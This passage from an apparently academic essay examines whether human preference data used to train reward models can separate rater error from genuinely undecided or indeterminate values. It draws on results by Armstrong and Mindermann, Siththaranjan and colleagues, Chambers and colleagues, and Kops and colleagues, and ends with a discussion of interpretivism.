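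This part of the analysis measures inconsistency by how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, compared with a baseline for that person, rather than by asking the same question twice. Prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully separates mild cases from severe ones may count as inconsistent, while someone who gives them all the same score will look reliable.

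Even with a better measure, it would be hard to decide whom to remove. A person who is torn about a prompt and a person who isn't paying attention can both give it very different scores on different days. Discarding both would leave a dataset dominated by people who find the questions easy, much as Flanigan and Si's worst-performing learner kept only the pairs that people found easy to decide. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent people produces better reward models.

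## Would unlimited data settle the question?

A developer who doesn't want to discard torn people along with careless ones might hope that enough answers would tell them apart. More answers do at least give a more precise estimate of how likely a person is to choose each option. Suppose the interviewer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every probability of the woman saying "home" as equally likely. After five answers of "home" in ten, the interviewer's estimate of that probability is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. After 500 in 1,000, the estimate is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.016.

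The interviewer is now nearly certain how often she says "home" but is no closer to knowing why. One hypothesis is that her values don't rank the job near her family (H) against the job abroad (A), and she picks at random with equal odds. Another is that she prefers H but errs half the time. Both hypotheses give any record of answers the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. An interviewer who first thought the random-choice hypothesis twice as likely as the error hypothesis will still think so after a million answers.

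### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers often divide uncertainty into a reducible part, which more data would remove, and an irreducible part, which would remain. The interviewer's uncertainty about the interviewee's next answer has both parts. If "home" counts as 1 and "abroad" as 0, the variance of the next answer is 0.25, whether the interviewer has seen ten answers or 1,000. After ten answers, about 8% of that variance comes from not knowing the interviewee's exact probability of saying "home". After 1,000, only about 0.1% does, and the rest is irreducible for someone who records only her answers.

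The irreducible part is different from error. If she flips a coin between jobs that her values leave unranked, nobody can predict her answer from the facts about the jobs, yet neither answer is a mistake. Errors can also be predictable. If she misreads the foreign contract whenever she has slept badly, someone who tracks her sleep can predict the resulting errors.

Which variation in choices counts as irreducible also depends on what the observer records. If a person's answers follow the exchange rate, they look random until the interviewer records the rate. So whether unlimited data would settle the question depends on the kind of data.

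### One answer each from a hundred people

Pooling answers from different people hides even more, including whether each person chooses consistently. Suppose two groups of a hundred graduates choose between H and A. In the first group, fifty people always pick H and fifty always pick A. In the second, everyone flips a coin for each answer. If each person answers once, both groups can produce fifty answers of each kind. If each person answers twice, nobody in the first group changes their answer, while about fifty people in the second group do.

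Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third group, whose members would decline to choose if they could and flip a coin if they can't. To compare such groups, they score "home" as +1, "abroad" as −1 and neither as 0, so that each person has an average score for the question. They then define three quantities:

- μ is the average score across everyone, which measures the overall direction of preference.
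- τ is the variance of people's average scores, which measures persistent disagreement between them.
- α is the share of answers that would be neither "home" nor "abroad" if people were free to say so.

| Group | μ | τ | α | Change their answer if asked twice | Decline to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always H, half always A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone varies but always names a job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
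| Everyone is undecided | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that single forced answers reveal only μ. Any values of α and τ fit those answers as long as α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². Suppose 70% of the graduates say "home", which makes μ equal to 0.4. As many as 60% could be undecided, because the other 40% would always say "home" and half of the undecided would add another 30%.

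A developer can measure τ by asking the same people the same question twice. Two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with herself, and the difference between the two rates is exactly τ/2. The developer can measure α by letting people decline to choose, and needs both kinds of data to learn all three quantities.

Depending on the group, a developer could average out the variation, give different people different answers, or ask more questions. Saravanan and colleagues simulated all three cases with identical patterns of forced answers, and a rule that used only those answers did little better than chance. Repeating questions revealed which groups were divided, and letting people decline to answer revealed which were undecided. Only a rule that used both kinds of data reliably chose the right response for all three groups, and it needed at most 64 repeated pairs and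 64 answers with the option to decline per question. Because the simulated people followed the theory's assumptions exactly, the simulations illustrate the theorem but do not test it on real behaviour.

One of those assumptions is that undecided people flip a fair coin when they have to choose. If they all say "home" instead, even μ can't be recovered from single answers, and repeated answers make them look like people with a firm preference. The theory also assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on her first, which is doubtful if she remembers it. α doesn't distinguish ties from refusals or from options a person can't rank.

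The middle row of the table is the hardest to interpret. It includes people who have a preference but often err, and a woman who adopts one of her admissible utility functions each time and confidently names the job it favours. Their data are the same because she never declines to choose. Averaging out the variation makes sense for the people who err, but for her it would produce an artificial compromise between two ways of weighing family and pay.

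### Hidden context

A learner that pools anonymous answers doesn't know who gave them, and it can lack other relevant information too. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the learner as input. In one of their examples, a chatbot that advises on college admissions learns mostly from high-income students. Because these students prefer other content, the chatbot says less about a grant that low-income students rely on. The hidden context here is the student's income. It can also be the day of the week, the criterion that raters were told to apply, or a random misjudgement.

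They prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair is equally common, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This can produce a ranking that nobody has. Suppose the woman's ranking of H, A and the compromise job (M) depends on the day:

- On 60% of days, she ranks H first, A second and M third.
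- On 40% of days, she ranks A first, M second and H third.

If the learner sees only choices between H and A, it ranks H first, because she picks H 60% of the time. Once M is included, H wins 60% of its comparisons on average, A wins 70%, because it beats H on 40% of days and M every day, and M wins 20%. The learner now ranks the jobs A, H, M, which isn't her ranking on any day. Adding a job she never ranks first has reversed the order of the other two, and more data would only make the learner more confident in the result.

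Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. They tried this on data that combined two sets of ratings, one favouring helpful answers and the other harmless ones, and detected that something was missing from the learner's inputs. A wide range of scores is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. Their definition of what can be missing includes random misjudgement, which could widen the range as easily as a real conflict of values.

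Anonymous answers also don't show how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that a learner can't recover people's average utility from such answers when their preferences differ. If 60% of graduates slightly prefer H and 40% strongly prefer A, average utility may be higher for A, but if they all feel equally strongly, it is higher for H. In both cases, 60% of the answers favour H.

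Later research addresses whether a developer can at least work out which types of people gave the answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise choices can be insufficient when groups with different preferences are mixed together. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state as a proposition that pairwise choices can't identify the mix of types and that rankings of three or more options are necessary.

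Two populations can rank jobs differently and still give the same pairwise results. In one population, half the people rank three jobs H, M, A and half rank them A, M, H. In another, half rank them M, H, A and half rank them A, H, M. Each job wins half of its comparisons in both populations, so one anonymous pairwise answer per person can't be used to tell them apart. Full rankings from everyone can, because nobody in the first population ranks M, the compromise job, first, while half of the second population does.

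Asking for rankings may let the developer learn the mix of types, but it can also make indecision harder to detect, because someone who can't rank H against A has to put one of them higher.

### Can behaviour separate what people want from how they fail?

So far, the observer has lacked some information, such as who gave an answer or on which day. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

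They describe the person with two components. A reward function, R, represents what she wants, and a planner, p, turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and limitations. Her behaviour, π, is the result of applying the planner to the reward function:

p(R) = π.

An observer who knows π cannot infer R without assumptions about the planner, because a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is would be consistent with any R. An observer who tries to act in the person's interests could therefore go badly wrong. A related theorem implies that, whatever the observer does, there is some reward function under which the result falls short of the best possible by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

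The natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces whatever she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and she always succeeds.
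- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always fails.

These explanations are short because they contain little beyond the information needed to reproduce her behaviour, which any explanation must contain. A sensible explanation has to add more, for example that she underrates distant jobs when she is tired, by how much, and in which situations.

Favoring simpler explanations also can't distinguish her wants from their opposites, because every explanation has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both the reward function and the planner's response to it. If one explanation is that she loves her family and is good at staying near them, its counterpart is that she wants to get away from them and does the reverse of what would achieve it.

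Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about absurd and reversed explanations for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex. Their evidence is that biases vary in size between situations, that people and cultures disagree about what is irrational, and that nobody has found a simple formula for separating wants from mistakes. The result about reversed explanations doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that an observer can't identify the right explanation by simplicity alone.

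Asking the woman what she wants doesn't avoid the problem. Saying "I made a mistake" is more behavior, and a planner could produce it whatever her reward function was. To treat what she says as evidence, the observer has to assume that such statements usually track what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative and say that an observer can't get them from observation alone. They think people share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

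### Does the argument carry over to indeterminacy?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss incomplete preferences. Their reward function assigns every option a number, so any two options are either ranked or tied. We can extend the argument by replacing the reward function with a set of admissible utility functions and letting the planner specify what the woman does when those functions rank her options differently.

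Their first result then carries over easily. A planner that ignores its input can produce the same behaviour from one utility function, from two that conflict, or from a set so varied that it ranks no two jobs. Without assumptions about how she chooses, no amount of behaviour can show whether her values are indeterminate.

The result about reversed explanations is harmless here. Reversing all her utility functions changes a preference for H over C, the job two hours from her family, into a preference for C over H. But if the functions disagreed about H and A before the reversal, they still disagree after it. An observer who couldn't tell her preferences from their opposites might still know which pairs she leaves unranked.

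A different redescription causes more trouble. Suppose she picks one of her two admissible functions at random each time she chooses. Both jobs average 18 across the two functions, so an observer could say instead that each job is worth 18 to her and that she misjudges them, sometimes overrating H by 2 and underrating A by 3, and sometimes doing the reverse. If the observer treats every other job the same way, this account predicts exactly the same choices from every menu.

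The second account isn't much more complicated than the first, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either. The observer can explain why her misjudgements of different jobs fit together so neatly, which might otherwise seem suspicious, by saying that she gives too much weight to family on some days and too much to pay on others. Those weights are mistakes only if some other weighting is correct for her, and the two accounts differ on whether one is.

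This means that some assumption about what counts as a mistake has to come from outside the choices. It doesn't make all explanations equally good. The absurd ones are easy to dismiss because almost everyone shares the assumptions that rule them out. People are much less likely to agree on whether someone who gives her family more weight on some days than on others is making a mistake.

### What an observer can recover with assumptions

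With the right assumptions, unlimited data can reveal a great deal. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, imagine an experimenter, Alice, who asks a subject, Bob, to choose between randomly drawn pairs of options. Bob sometimes makes mistakes. Alice can still learn his preference if, along with some technical conditions, the following hold:

- Bob can compare every pair, and his preference is continuous, so a strict preference survives very small changes to the options.
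- His preference is locally strict. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options very close to x and y for which the first is strictly better.
- Alice has correctly specified a class of preferences that includes his, and no sequence of preferences in the class gets ever closer to one outside it.
- The pairs cover the whole range of options, and the chance of drawing two that he finds exactly equal is zero.
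- Whenever he prefers one option, he picks it more than half the time.

Alice chooses, from the class she has specified, the preference that Bob's answers contradict least often. As the number of answers grows, her estimate almost certainly gets as close to his true preference as she likes. She doesn't need to know how often he errs or whether he errs more on some pairs than others, and his preference doesn't have to be transitive.

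Alice learns about each pair from his answers about similar ones, because the chance of drawing the same pair twice is zero. Local strictness makes this possible by ruling out broad regions where he is indifferent. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because, as Chambers and colleagues point out, a person indifferent between everything could make any choices at all.

The condition on the class of preferences also matters. Suppose Bob always prefers higher pay, and Alice asks him only about jobs with some pay. Under a rival hypothesis, he prefers higher pay except near zero, where he likes a job with no pay as much as the best-paid one. For any finite set of questions, some version of this hypothesis has its exception below the lowest pay Alice has asked about. If the class she considers includes all these versions, she may never learn what he thinks of unpaid work.

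These assumptions allow almost any pattern of error but not indeterminacy. Suppose Alice uses the method on the woman, whose values leave a wide range of jobs abroad unranked against H. If the woman flips a coin whenever a job falls within that range, no estimate of her preference within it will fit better than another in the long run, and Alice's conclusion will depend on chance. If the woman settles such choices by staying near her family, Alice will conclude that the woman prefers H to every job in the range.

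### Recovering incomplete preferences

*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) allows for incomplete preferences but excludes mistakes. In one application, everyone in a population shares an underlying ranking of four jobs, but some people can't distinguish jobs that are close together in the ranking. Type 1 can distinguish them all and always takes the best. Type 2 can't rank neighbouring jobs, so may take the best or the second-best. Type 3 may take any of the top three, and type 4 any of the four. The analyst sees only how many people take each job and wants to know how common each type is.

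Kops and colleagues argue that the analyst can recover the shares of the types from a single menu, knowing only which jobs each type might take. But their proof shows that the table of each type's choice probabilities is invertible, which gives the shares if the analyst knows those probabilities. Knowing only which probabilities are zero isn't enough. Suppose there are two jobs, only undecided people ever take the worse one, and 20% of the population takes it. If undecided people take it half the time, they make up 40% of the population, but if they take it 80% of the time, they make up only 25%.

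Repeated choices by the same people solve this problem. If half of those who took the worse job take it again the next time, undecided people must choose it half the time, so 40% of the population is undecided. If 80% take it again, 25% of the population is undecided. Two occasions are enough in this example because people who can rank the jobs never take the worse one. Kops and colleagues prove that, in their general framework, three occasions identify both the share of each type and its choice probabilities, except in rare cases, provided that the types differ enough in which options they might take. Each person's type must stay the same throughout, and given that type, their choices on different occasions must be independent.

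This inference is reliable only if people never choose by mistake. Suppose everyone knows which of the two jobs is better but ticks the wrong box 20% of the time. On the first occasion, 20% take the worse job, and 20% of those take it again on the second. The analyst will infer that undecided people take the worse job 20% of the time and that the whole population is undecided. Unlimited data would make the analyst certain of this false conclusion.

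The application also makes no distinction between being unable to rank two options and being indifferent between them. Like the threshold models, it leaves two options unranked only when they are close together on a single scale, so it poorly describes someone torn between her family and her career.

Chambers and colleagues can therefore measure error because they assume that preferences are complete, and Kops and colleagues can measure incompleteness because they assume that there is no error. An analyst who doubts both assumptions can't just combine the two methods. In the last example, a population whose members err on 20% of their choices looks exactly like one whose members are undecided and lean towards the better job. Letting people decline might separate these two populations, but only if they decline when they are undecided and not otherwise.

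### Is there always something to find?

Suppose the interviewer has all possible evidence and two explanations still fit it equally well. A natural view is that one of them is true and the interviewer can't tell which. Some philosophers would say instead that nothing makes either explanation true.

In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis each asked how someone could work out a stranger's attitudes and the meanings of her words from scratch. Both thought the interpreter must follow a principle of charity, which roughly means interpreting her as a largely reasonable person. Philosophers now use "interpretivism" for the stronger view that having an attitude consists in being assigned it by the best interpretation. On this view, there is no fact about what the woman prefers beyond what the best interpretation assigns to her.

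Interpretivism changes the significance of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. An observer who treats preferences as hidden facts has to hope that the normative assumptions are true. For an interpretivist, charity in interpretation is part of what makes something a preference. The interpretivist can therefore reject as false the explanation that the woman wants the opposite of everything she pursues, because it is a bad interpretation, rather than treat it as a possibility that the evidence fails to exclude.

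It also offers an account of value indeterminacy. If the best interpretation that ranks H first and the best one that ranks A first are equally good, and no other is better, then neither ranking is determinately hers. The indeterminacy consists in that tie. Lewis accepted that ties could arise when no interpretation satisfied every constraint perfectly and several came equally close. He refused to believe that two perfect interpretations could differ in substance, and said that a proof that they could would only show that some constraint was missing.

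But not every tie has this effect. The interviewer's two hypotheses were that she prefers H and often errs, and that she has no preference between H and A. If these interpretations tie, it is indeterminate whether her values are indeterminate.

The principle of charity may break this tie. If she splits her answers evenly, she makes five mistakes in ten on the first interpretation and none on the second, so the second seems more charitable. But an interpreter who always chose the interpretation with the fewest mistakes would never find any. If she said "home" 999 times and "abroad" once, the interpreter could avoid attributing even one mistake to her by denying that she has any preference between the jobs. That would be a poor interpretation of someone who almost always chooses to stay near her family. Somewhere between an even split and 999 to 1, error becomes the better interpretation, though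 there may be no exact point at which it does.

The alternative is to treat preferences as inner states that cause a person's choices and reports but can exist without showing up in either. The woman could then have a ranking of the two jobs that she doesn't know about and that no choice or report of hers would reveal. If two interpretations fit the evidence equally well, that would show only that the evidence can't decide between them. But she may also have no ranking. Whatever in her mind corresponds to caring about her family and her career may never have combined into a comparison of the jobs, and then her values would be indeterminate on this view too.

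Imagine two women who make the same choices and give the same reports in every possible situation. One has a stored ranking that she often fails to act on, and the other has no ranking and settles each choice by chance. Someone who thinks of preferences as inner states will say that only the first woman makes mistakes. An interpretivist who considers only behaviour has to treat them alike, which seems wrong if their minds work so differently. Lewis could distinguish them, because he allowed the interpreter to know every physical fact about a person, including facts about her brain.

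Believers in inner states have to explain why the first woman's stored state counts as a ranking of the jobs, since it makes no difference to what she does or says. A brain scan might find a signal that is always stronger for H than for A. To call that signal her preference, a researcher would have to show that it goes with preference when people's choices and reports are clear, and then assume that it means the same thing when they are unclear.
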